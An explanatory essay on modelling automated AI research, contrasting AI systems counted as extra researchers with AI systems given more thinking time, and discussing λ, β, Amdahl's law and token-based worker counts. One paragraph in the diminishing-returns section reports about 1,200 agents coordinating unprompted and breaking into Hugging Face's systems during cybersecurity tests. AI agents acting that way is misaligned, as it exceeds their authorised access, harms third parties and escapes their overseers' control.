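# Modelling automated AI research as more researchers or as more thinking time

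## How a model turns research into a pace of progress

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems for much of the work of building the next ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the developer Anthropic, where the AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Economists and forecasters want to know how much faster AI would improve if such systems took over the research altogether. Their models are small, often a single equation, and in each they must decide what an AI researcher adds. They can treat it as one more researcher working alongside the others, or as a researcher who thinks faster and so gets more thinking done between experiments.

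*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, imagines a laboratory called AutomatedCorp that replaces its 4,000 staff with 200,000 copies of an AI researcher. Each copy matches the best humans in the field and works 50 times as fast as the staff did, with a factor of three coming from working around the clock. A modeller could multiply the 50-fold increase in number by the 50-fold increase in speed and treat the laboratory as having 2,500 times as many researchers, or ten million. Or the modeller could keep the two increases separate and treat the laboratory as having 50 times as many researchers, each of whom does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year.

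The total hours of thought are the same in both cases, but it can matter a good deal whether they happen in parallel or one after another. If a proof takes one mathematician a year of steady work, 365 mathematicians can't finish it in a day. Greenblatt and Lifland's own best guess is a speed-up of about 20, far below 2,500. "Speed-up" here means how many times faster algorithmic progress runs than it would with human researchers alone. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power produce a more capable or cheaper AI system. They reach the figure of 20 by comparing imaginary companies, without a formula. An estimate that uses a formula has to start with what AI researchers do all day.

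### The research cycle

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work, and most of what they described forms a loop. A researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as that a change to a network's architecture would make it cheaper to train. The researcher then plans an experiment in detail, codes a prototype, perhaps creates a new dataset, and does a lot of debugging before running the experiment. If it runs on a large cluster, someone also has to allocate the computers, submit the jobs and watch the logs for errors. Finally, the researcher interprets the result, decides whether it supports the hypothesis, and forms the next one.

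In each research cycle, researchers form a hypothesis, write code, run an experiment and interpret the results. Running the experiment takes computing power, while the other steps take thinking, and interpretation can't start until the experiment ends. Faster thinking therefore shortens every step except the experiment, whereas more researchers can keep more cycles going at once if there are enough machines for all of them.

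The thinking steps also differ from one another. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time choosing a research direction, though a project's success depended on it, and most of their time writing code and fixing errors. In 2024 all eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, and to leave hypotheses and interpretation largely to people. They were right about coding, but the rest of the forecast looks less certain now, since Chan and colleagues point to work in which AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

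Once AI systems do the research, a laboratory needs computing power for two purposes. Experiment compute trains and tests candidate ideas. Inference compute runs the AI researchers, so it replaces spending on salaries. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put 90 per cent of its research compute into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs. They found no data on what share laboratories spend on inference for research. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but the starting share is unknown, so the current share is too.

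The two numbers in the opening example also come from inference compute. Greenblatt and Lifland give AutomatedCorp ten million H100s, a type of AI chip, and assume that it uses a fifth of them to run its AI researchers. A copy that thinks at 50 times human speed occupies about ten chips, so those two million chips can run 200,000 copies. A copy at human speed would need only a fifth of a chip, so the same chips could run ten million. If N is the number of copies, as a multiple of the human workforce, and s is their thinking speed, then on these assumptions the hardware roughly fixes the product of N and s, and the laboratory has some freedom in how to split it. (In practice, slower copies use the chips somewhat more efficiently.) The distinction between more copies and faster copies is therefore a practical matter as well as a modelling convention, because if one is more useful, a laboratory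 will want to choose it.

### The law of motion

Most models of automated research borrow their core from the economics of innovation. Chan and colleagues write it like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the laboratory's methods, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level, so a new method that halves the computing power doubles A. Their simple yardstick is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at its basic task of predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. Chan and colleagues want A to cover new abilities as well as savings in computing power, but admit that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.

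E is research effort. In the full sense that means human and AI thinking together with experiments, but Chan and colleagues set compute and data aside for simplicity, which leaves labour alone. (Cunningham and colleagues write L for labour and keep E for experiment compute, so the letters need watching from one paper to the next.)

The parallel exponent, λ, determines how much adding researchers increases the pace of progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Two reasons to expect a smaller gain are that researchers duplicate one another's work and that some of the most valuable work can't be split among people working at the same time. If λ is 0.5, the pace is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers gives ten times the pace. The value 0.5 is only for illustration, and estimates of λ vary widely (an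 average that Chan and colleagues use is above 1).

If AutomatedCorp in the opening example counts as 2,500 times the researchers, its pace at λ = 0.5 is 50 times the human one. If the exponent applies only to the 50-fold headcount, the factor is about 7, and the modeller still has to decide what effect the 50-fold thinking speed has. The equation has a single input for labour and does not specify how to treat thinking speed.

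The difficulty parameter β is easiest to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the absolute pace into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, the same effort yields slower proportional growth as methods improve. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. If λ is below 1, a laboratory must then more than double its number of researchers to keep its old growth rate. At λ = 0.5, it needs four times as many for every doubling of A.

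Cunningham and colleagues trace this form to economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In his 2004 survey, *Growth and Ideas*, Jones writes φ for the 1−β in the equation above and gives two pictures for it. If φ is positive, researchers stand on the shoulders of earlier ones, and each finds more than their predecessors did. If φ is negative, research is like a fishing pond where the easiest fish were caught first. These pictures can mislead a little, because when φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher finds more in absolute terms, but the percentage growth of knowledge still slows unless the number of researchers rises.

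The best-known evidence that it does slow comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues (2020) found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

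Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an automated laboratory: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. Of these, the equation includes only diminishing returns, through λ and β.

### Elasticity and Amdahl's law

Economists describe each link in the model by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others are held fixed. For a power law, the elasticity equals the exponent. λ is therefore the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research effort, and at λ = 0.5, one per cent more effort raises the pace by about half a per cent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the elasticity is the slope of the curve. If more compute provides more AI researchers, and more AI researchers speed up progress, then multiplying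 the elasticities of the two steps gives the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to compute. Cunningham and colleagues build their whole analysis from such products.

An elasticity describes the effect of small changes, and it may not stay the same over a 50-fold increase. Greenblatt and Lifland in effect assume that it falls as a company grows. Their allowance for crowding amounts to an exponent of 0.7 as the company grows from 800 to 4,000 people, and 0.3 as it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. With these exponents, the fivefold expansion and the 50-fold expansion each multiply the pace of progress by a little over 3. Cunningham and colleagues also do not assume that λ and β are constant.

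The speed of the individual researcher calls for a different piece of arithmetic. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, concerns a job whose steps follow one another when only some of the steps get faster. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let a share f of it become s times faster. That share now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f. The speed-up is the old time over the new:

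speed-up = 1 / (f/s + 1 − f)

Some of Owen's interviewees described working days that suggested AI agents might automate half their hours. If agents do that half 50 times faster (f = 0.5, s = 50), the speed-up is 1.96, and even infinitely fast agents would raise it only to 2. With s still at 50, the speed-up is about 8.5 at f = 0.9 and about 34 at f = 0.99. In the last case, the one per cent of work still done at its old pace keeps the speed-up about a third below 50.

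Two cautions apply when f comes from interviews like these. First, f must be a share of elapsed time, not of working hours. A week spent waiting for a run adds a full week to a project but very little working time. One interviewee said more broadly that automation's effect on research could be much larger or smaller than any estimate based on hours. Second, the formula assumes that the work keeps the same steps in the same proportions, but researchers with fifty times as long to think before each run might well choose different runs.

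### The first speed-up and what comes after it

A prediction that automation will make research ten times faster may be about the speed of research on the day AI systems take over the work, or about whether progress keeps getting faster in the years after. People often treat these as the same claim, as the mathematician I. J. Good did in 1965 when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion need not follow, because ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour or computing power, and they treat full automation as a separate matter.

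In the law of motion, β has no influence on the day of automation because the laboratory's methods, A, have not yet changed. If research effort grows by some factor, the pace of progress rises by that factor raised to the power λ. As A then increases, new improvements get harder to find at a rate set by β, but better methods also give the laboratory more or better AI researchers, which raises E. Progress keeps accelerating only if the gain in researchers outweighs the added difficulty, which in the simplest version of the model requires λ to exceed β.

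With the hundredfold staff, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, growth jumps to ten times its old rate. If the number of copies then stays fixed, growth falls to five times the old rate by the time A has doubled. Once A has risen tenfold, growth is back at the old rate, though the laboratory has far better methods. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a fade of this sort, but still think a speed-up above 20 would probably yield at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in its first year.

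Evidence on continued acceleration can also leave the size of the first speed-up unknown. Cunningham and colleagues show that if an industry has improved at a steady rate while its research effort grew at a steady rate, the two growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β, in the notation used here. A field where both are 0.5 would therefore have the same record as a field where both are 1. But if the number of researchers in each rose a hundredfold overnight, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in the first field and a hundredfold in the second.

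## AI systems counted as added researchers

The simplest way to put AI researchers into the law of motion is to treat them as extra staff. The modeller adds the number of AI copies that can do a researcher's job to the number of human researchers, and raises the total to the power λ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in effect write the total as

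L = H + A·K/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the laboratory's inference compute, A is the quality of its methods and c sets how much compute one copy needs. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. The same chips can also run twice as many copies if a better method halves the compute that each one uses.

### The case for counting heads

Economists can estimate how many researchers a field had from university and company employment records or, where no such records exist, by counting the people who published papers. The number of researchers in the United States grew a hundredfold over about seven decades, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, so economists can look at what happened to progress over that time. They have no comparable data on the effect of faster thinking, because people thought about as fast in 1930 as they do now.

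Chan and colleagues warn that a narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also drove progress, while a broad one counts too many people. The estimates depend on how fast the workforce grew, so leaving researchers out distorts them unless the number left out grew at the same rate as the number counted.

Counting AI systems as researchers also lets modellers use equations that economists have already estimated for other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, which is a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. It then sets λ at 3/4, to allow for researchers who get in one another's way, which lowers β to 2.4 and keeps the ratio of λ to β close to 0.3. It applies the same equation to a workforce enlarged by AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025),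 from Google DeepMind, also uses this equation and picks software development as perhaps the closest field with reasonable data. A modeller who gave thinking speed a separate exponent would have no such estimates to use.

The third advantage of headcount is that it directly links better software to a larger workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software runs twice as efficiently, so the same hardware now holds two AI researchers, who write two papers a month between them. In the model, each AI researcher needs less compute to run as the software improves, but never gets better or faster at the work.

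Chan and colleagues write the same link as E = kA, where E is research effort and k is a constant. If A measures how efficiently a given system runs, the equation is true almost by definition, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. If A measures how efficiently a laboratory can train a system of given ability, more efficient training gives the laboratory a more capable system, but no more copies of it. The equation then holds only if each gain in ability is worth a proportional gain in the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Existing estimates of λ and β for AI come from training efficiency, so they fit this second, weaker case.

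When the link holds, the workforce can grow very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

### From tokens to researchers

To use the equation, a modeller needs to know the number of copies, which Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI in their paper's supplement. They divide the number of tokens a laboratory can produce by the number a researcher's work takes. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word long on average.

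OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5·10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues take that as one researcher-day of work. Then

10^13 / (5·10^5) = 2·10^7

or 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way on the tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. For comparison, the leading laboratories together have roughly 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. Against that workforce, N would be about 2,000, with a range from 200 to 20,000.

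The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which Denain, Ho and Sevilla published in October 2025. They estimated OpenAI's daily tokens from its hardware and from its usage. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and business customers added another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Their median estimate was 19 trillion.

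They also measured a human workday in tokens in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which implies 80 million digital workers. But a token of human thought may be worth more or less than a token from a model, so they also used software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work on these tasks. That makes 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

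Other methods give lower figures. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's suggests that OpenAI could run only about 100,000 AI workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that each worker uses 57.6 million output tokens per month, or nearly 3 million per working day, and estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers. At that daily rate, the 10^13 tokens in the estimate by Chan and colleagues would support about 3.5 million researchers, which is within their range.

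All the token counts measure working days of research per calendar day, so they determine only the product of N and s, as the chips did at AutomatedCorp. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that it "glossed over" how fast the systems run.

### Three assumptions behind the count

The figure of 20 million depends on Chan and colleagues' assumption that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Forethought describes how this assumption could be wrong. The first system able to do all of AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of thought from a human expert, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The 20 million would then fall to 20,000 at most.

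Such a shortage might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware got cheaper. At those rates, the cost would fall a thousandfold in between about one year and a little over three. A laboratory could therefore have automated research for some time before it had millions of automated researchers.

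A second condition is quality. The benchmark figure of 5·10^5 tokens measures how much the models wrote in a run, so it equals a researcher-day only if the run got as much done as a good researcher would have in eight hours. Forethought noted in March 2025 that AI systems could beat human experts on some research tasks with a two-hour limit, but that humans did better when both had more time. AI systems have improved a lot since then, but Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. Epoch AI limited its own count to tasks that AI systems could already do.

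The third condition concerns who gets the chips. The 10^13 tokens are everything OpenAI could generate, and many of them now go to customers. If OpenAI gave a tenth to research, the count would fall to 2 million. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller figures, collected from the companies. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation reported using 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. Even on the generous assumption that an agent workday is worth a full day of a researcher's time, OpenAI's N was then about 6, while the hardware count would put it in the hundreds or thousands.

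Chan and colleagues' published range reflects only uncertainty about tokens per researcher-day, so it does not account for any of these three conditions. Errors in the count matter less when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, that hundredfold range still changes the predicted pace tenfold, and the choice of λ can matter just as much.

### Converting speed and ability into headcount

AI systems doing research may also think faster or better than people. A model with a single input for labour has to represent both advantages as additional researchers.

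If an AI copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person, the modeller counts it as 50 researchers. This assumes that an hour of thought contributes the same amount whoever does the thinking, and whether the hours run in sequence or in parallel. The conversion can underestimate the fast copy's contribution. If λ is 0.5 because researchers duplicate one another's work, 50 of them raise the pace only about sevenfold. But a single fast thinker remembers what it tried an hour ago and has no colleagues to duplicate, so this reduction should not apply to it. The conversion can also overestimate the copy's contribution, because the copy still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

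Forethought mostly avoids the question by assuming that laboratories use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than to run each copy faster. Elsewhere it lists faster running among the improvements that multiply the benefit of better training, and says that a system able to do a month's thinking each day could significantly speed up later progress. But in the equation, faster running, like extra copies, only adds to the quantity of the same research labour.

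Greater ability is harder to convert into a number of added researchers. Forethought says that an improvement in capability "doubles" the software if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. Applying this definition still requires an estimate of how many more researchers would match a given improvement in ability.

Davidson looks for the rate at which ability converts into numbers of researchers in small differences between people. In his illustration, making every researcher one standard deviation more productive does as much good as tripling their number, and either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. (These figures imply a λ of about 0.37, because 3 to the power 0.37 is about 1.5.) The modeller then enters each standard deviation of ability as a tripling of the workforce. Speeding up progress tenfold takes between five and six such steps, so the modeller enters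 that gain in ability as roughly 500 times as many researchers.

Davidson doesn't think that 500 average researchers could do what a genius does, and he accepts that perhaps no number of them could. He defends the model by arguing that it makes two unrealistic assumptions, which he hopes roughly cancel out. It counts greater ability as more copies, and it assumes that adding copies keeps helping without limit. If most of the "copies" are really gains in ability, and greater ability does keep helping, the predicted pace can still be about right.

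That defence requires the effect of the first standard deviation to be right and every later one to add the same proportion. Davidson has two different estimates of the first effect. His model implies that ten times the effective training compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, makes research about four times as fast. When he recalculated the effect from a survey of laboratory researchers and an estimate of how much compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones, he got 2.2 times. He wasn't sure the lower figure was right, because with his other assumptions it implied that a laboratory would gain less from doubling its effective training compute than from running twice as many copies of its existing system.

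There is no direct evidence on the second requirement once AI systems are better than every human researcher. One argument for valuing the later steps more than the first is that a researcher far better than anyone before can find many ideas that are easy for that researcher but were out of reach for everyone else. Chan and colleagues make the related point that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If they are right, a headcount calibrated on ordinary researchers would undervalue the most capable systems. Such a headcount could also overvalue them, because the gains from one standard deviation among people may not repeat indefinitely.

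### Why more copies should bring diminishing returns

Economists who set λ below 1 call the effect "stepping on toes", and Whitfill and Wu call it a parallelisation penalty. The most familiar cause is duplicated work. In a field with 1,000 equally promising ideas, where each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices, a hundred researchers would try about 95 different ideas. A thousand would try about 632, and ten thousand would try nearly all of them. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of ideas tried by about 6.6, and the second by only about 1.6. Real researchers do better than this because they talk to each other and read each other's papers, but they also crowd into fashionable topics.

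A thousand copies of one AI system could do worse than if each picked an idea at random, because they may rank the ideas almost the same way and start with the same one. Human researchers tend to rank ideas differently because they differ in training, background and taste. The copies may also make the same mistakes, which makes them less useful for checking each other's work.

The third cause is coordination. A laboratory with 4,000 people has about 8 million possible pairs of colleagues, while one with 200,000 copies has about 20 billion. Nobody needs to talk to everybody, but someone has to divide up the work, notice when two groups are solving the same problem and decide which results go into the next system. Those jobs grow with the workforce and take time away from research.

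The usual reply is that AI copies should find much of this easier than people do. A new employee needs months to learn a codebase, but a new copy can start with whatever its original knew, including its unfinished work. Epoch AI suggests that if millions of digital workers could learn from their work and share the knowledge, they would accumulate it much faster than people. A laboratory can also give each copy a different idea to test, which removes the worst duplication in the random example.

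Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work on cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents coordinated without being asked to, using a makeshift message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that more than a thousand agents can organise some kinds of joint work, but it provides little evidence about λ because the agents were attacking computers rather than doing research.

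Copies of an AI system that read the same notes and start from the same memories spend less effort on coordination, but their ideas are likely to become more alike. A laboratory could keep some groups apart so that they develop different approaches, as universities do without planning it, but it would then have to spend more effort on coordination.

The two sides disagree about a thought experiment in which a laboratory can either make n copies of one very able researcher or hire n more people. Those who favour the copies point out that good researchers are scarce, so each round of hiring brings in people who are less able on average, while every copy is as able as the original. The copies would start with only her training and ideas, but they could change fields and learn new methods, as people often do. On this view, doubling the copies roughly doubles the research effort.

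Sceptics agree that the first few copies of a researcher would help, but they expect problems once the copies make up the whole company and everyone has the same blind spots. They argue that scientific progress has usually come from collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people, and seldom from a single genius. They also doubt that running a chatbot five times produces research ideas five times as good, and note that AI systems have needed exponentially more compute for steady gains in accuracy. The reply to this last point is that the copies would be working on many different tasks, rather than all trying to get one answer right.

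I think the sceptics have the better argument about very large numbers and the weaker one about small numbers.

Ten copies of an excellent researcher are clearly more useful than ten weaker hires, and their shared blind spots do little harm. But by the time a laboratory has 200,000 copies, it has long since covered the ideas that researcher would think of first, so adding more mostly helps if the copies can be made to think differently.

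A single fixed λ can't describe both the gradual growth of a human workforce and the sudden addition of many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these growth equations against growth of a few per cent a year, and that in the limit the equations imply infinite progress from infinite labour. They cite Trammell's argument that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. The existing estimates of λ all come from human workforces that grew over years or decades, whereas a laboratory that automates its research could add a thousand times its staff within weeks.

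## AI systems treated as more thinking time between experiments

A modeller can represent a fast AI researcher as one who has more time to think before the next result arrives, rather than as many ordinary researchers. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post preferred this approach, describing an AI workforce as more people "who can effectively think for longer between experiments". The modeller can then ask how much thinking time helps on its own.

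### Fifty years of thought in a calendar year

For researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, a calendar year is equivalent to 50 years of work. Their computers are no faster, so to them the computers seem to run 50 times slower. An experiment that takes four calendar days takes 200 days of their time, and a three-month training run takes more than twelve years. Over a calendar year, the laboratory can do the same amount of computing as before, but its researchers have the equivalent of 50 years to think about the results.

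Changing the clock changes nothing in the laboratory, but it gives a limit on what faster thinking can achieve. Let P(s, r) be the pace of progress per calendar year when researchers think s times as fast as people and computers run r times as fast as today's. Today's pace is P(1, 1). If thinking and computing both ran 50 times faster, everything would happen in the same order and with the same results, like a film at 50 times the normal speed, and a year's progress would take about a week. In general,

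P(s, s) = s · P(1, 1)

Now return the computers to their ordinary speed and leave the researchers fast. This can't help, because a laboratory with fast computers could always get the same effect by waiting before it looked at its results. So

P(s, 1) ≤ s · P(1, 1)

and researchers who think s times faster can speed up progress at most s times.

How far the speed-up falls short of s depends on how much the experiments hold the researchers back. The same change of clock gives an exact measure of this:

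speed-up / s = P(1, 1/s) / P(1, 1)

The right-hand side is the share of its present pace that a human laboratory would keep if its computers suddenly ran s times slower. If s is 50, a laboratory that would keep its whole pace gets the full 50-fold speed-up from faster thinking, one that would keep a fifth gets a tenfold speed-up, and one that would keep only a fiftieth gets no speed-up. Anyone who expects a tenfold speed-up from thinking 50 times faster must therefore also expect human researchers with computers 50 times slower to work at a fifth of their present pace. AI researchers can form a view on that from their own experience, without imagining what a much faster mind would do.

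The argument also constrains the exponents in a model. If the pace is proportional to a power of thinking speed and a power of computer speed, the two exponents must add up to 1, because doubling both speeds exactly doubles the pace. For example, if the exponent on thinking speed is 0.6, the exponent on computer speed must be 0.4. This rule doesn't apply to λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, because a laboratory with twice the staff and twice the chips doesn't necessarily work twice as fast.

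The limit applies only to thinking speed. A laboratory that also runs more copies, or copies with better research judgement, could exceed it. The part that stays slow includes the computers and anything else a laboratory has to wait for, such as data from the outside world.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the benefit of more thinking time by asking what would happen with less of it. They compare AutomatedCorp, their automated laboratory, with two companies that have human staff. NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has far less time, fewer people and nobody of above-median ability. The comparison measures AutomatedCorp's time as its researchers experience it, so one calendar year counts as 50 years.

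| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years in total | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

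All three companies have the same total computing power, but their researchers do very different amounts of thinking. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, NormalCorp has 2,500 and AutomatedCorp has one.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp does in its week. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar step in the other direction, with 50 times as much time, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers. If the step down to SlowCorp reduces progress tenfold, they reason, the step up to AutomatedCorp should increase it at least roughly tenfold. Their best guess is 20-fold. To allow for crowding, they give SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff rather than a fiftieth.

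If computing power alone determines how fast research goes, SlowCorp should do nearly as well as NormalCorp, since it has just as many chip-years. Most people find that hard to believe of a company with 800 unremarkable researchers and a week to work in. Anyone who doubts it but still thinks computing power is the limit has to explain why human researchers happen to be at the point where less thinking would greatly slow progress but more would hardly help.

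Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones, but who have as much computing power as we do. If these aliens drew up the same table with themselves as NormalCorp, their AutomatedCorp would look much like an ordinary human company. An alien who argued that computing power was already the limit, and that faster researchers would add little, would be wrong if the human NormalCorp really does far outperform SlowCorp. Human researchers who make this argument about AI could be making the same mistake. To rule that out, they would need evidence that returns to thinking start to fall at about the human level, either from experiments that vary the amount of labour or from a detailed understanding of how the research works.

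The alien example is a good reason not to assume that people are at a special point. It doesn't help estimate the size of the effect, because the factor of ten is still a guess about a company that nobody has observed.

### Objections to the symmetry

There are several objections that the slowdown from NormalCorp to SlowCorp might be larger than the speedup from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. One reader pointed out that laboratories have adapted their methods to today's ratio of staff to chips, so a SlowCorp that appeared tomorrow would not know how to use 625,000 chips per researcher. If AI companies had always had so little human time, they would have developed training runs that used many more chips and finished in a day, and they would have automated the search for good settings. SlowCorp would then still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less. Part of the tenfold slowdown therefore comes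 from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp would get no corresponding speedup.

Greenblatt and Lifland's closest reply is that the computing power available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, so research can't depend on keeping one narrow ratio. The reader answered, rightly it seems, that this growth took years and that methods adapted along the way. AutomatedCorp would also start with methods designed for a different ratio, though it would have plenty of thinking time to change them. The objection is a reason to lower the estimate of ten, but no one knows by how much.

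A related objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so a large change in either direction would leave them with a worse mix. A wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water, but would gain very little with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much for AI. They point to the growth in computing power, and to the fact that companies can't buy faster employees, or much better ones, at any price. Companies therefore didn't choose the present speed of human thought to suit their chips.

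Greenblatt and Lifland concede more on two other points. First, a year may be worth more than 50 separate weeks, because people need time to get started and to switch between tasks. Fifty years may also be worth more than 50 separate years for the same reason, but they expect the effect to be stronger for weeks, and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead. Second, a few exceptional researchers may matter more than the quality of everyone else. SlowCorp loses its exceptional people, while AutomatedCorp mostly gains more people as good as NormalCorp's best. An even comparison would make AutomatedCorp's best researchers better than any human, which Greenblatt and Lifland avoided to keep the example easy to picture.

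### Training runs that take more than a week

The table gives SlowCorp 50 times as many chips as NormalCorp for a fiftieth of the time, but the extra chips may not make up for the lost time. Today's largest training runs take longer than the week SlowCorp has, and a reader objected that ten times as many chips would not make a run ten times as fast, because the chips have to exchange data. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that for many problems, only more steps in sequence bring further progress, so parallel computation cannot replace serial computation. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies this to AI experiments. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes a technological advance such as faster chips.

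Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore all such effects. A cleaner version appears in the comments under their post. Every company has 10 million chips, but SlowCorp's run 50 times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp's run 50 times slower. This matches the change of clock exactly. It also makes AutomatedCorp's position harder than it looks in the table. In the original version, AutomatedCorp has 200,000 ordinary chips and 50 years, so it could spend five years on a single training run using 50,000 of them. Those five years are a tenth of a year in calendar time, so the real laboratory would have to spread the same run over 2.5 million chips. If it can't, its researchers have to wait.

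The reader who raised the problem also proposed a different SlowCorp, with 200,000 chips for 50 years and staff who meet for one four-hour session a year. Their total working time is about the same as a week around the clock, but they start each session with the results of a year's computing. The reader expected this company to do a lot better than the original SlowCorp, though still much worse than AutomatedCorp. If so, the original SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because its computing is squeezed into a week, which has nothing to do with how fast anyone thinks.

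### Whether small experiments are enough

Slow computers would matter less if AutomatedCorp's researchers could learn what they needed from small experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about this possibility, held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that each company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their estimates of how much the experimental work would speed up if experiments were run at smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold. They also gave examples of methods that work only on large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2.

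The history of language models gives the objection some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents extrapolated evidence that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The value of both depends on scale, so a laboratory that tested them only on small models could have badly misjudged them.

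Critics commenting on Greenblatt and Lifland's post concluded that progress depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest systems. On this view, the ten-million-fold growth in computing power isn't evidence that research can adapt to any ratio, because the scale of a useful experiment grew too. One critic, who had no inside figures, guessed that companies test new training methods with at least about a hundredth of the final run's computing power.

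One reply in the discussion was that some small-scale results do carry over to more powerful systems, since transformers and several other methods invented on much smaller models are still in use. Another was that a laboratory could build a smaller system. By that reply's estimate, using a thousandth of the training compute would set the laboratory back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could make up in about five months at ten times today's pace.

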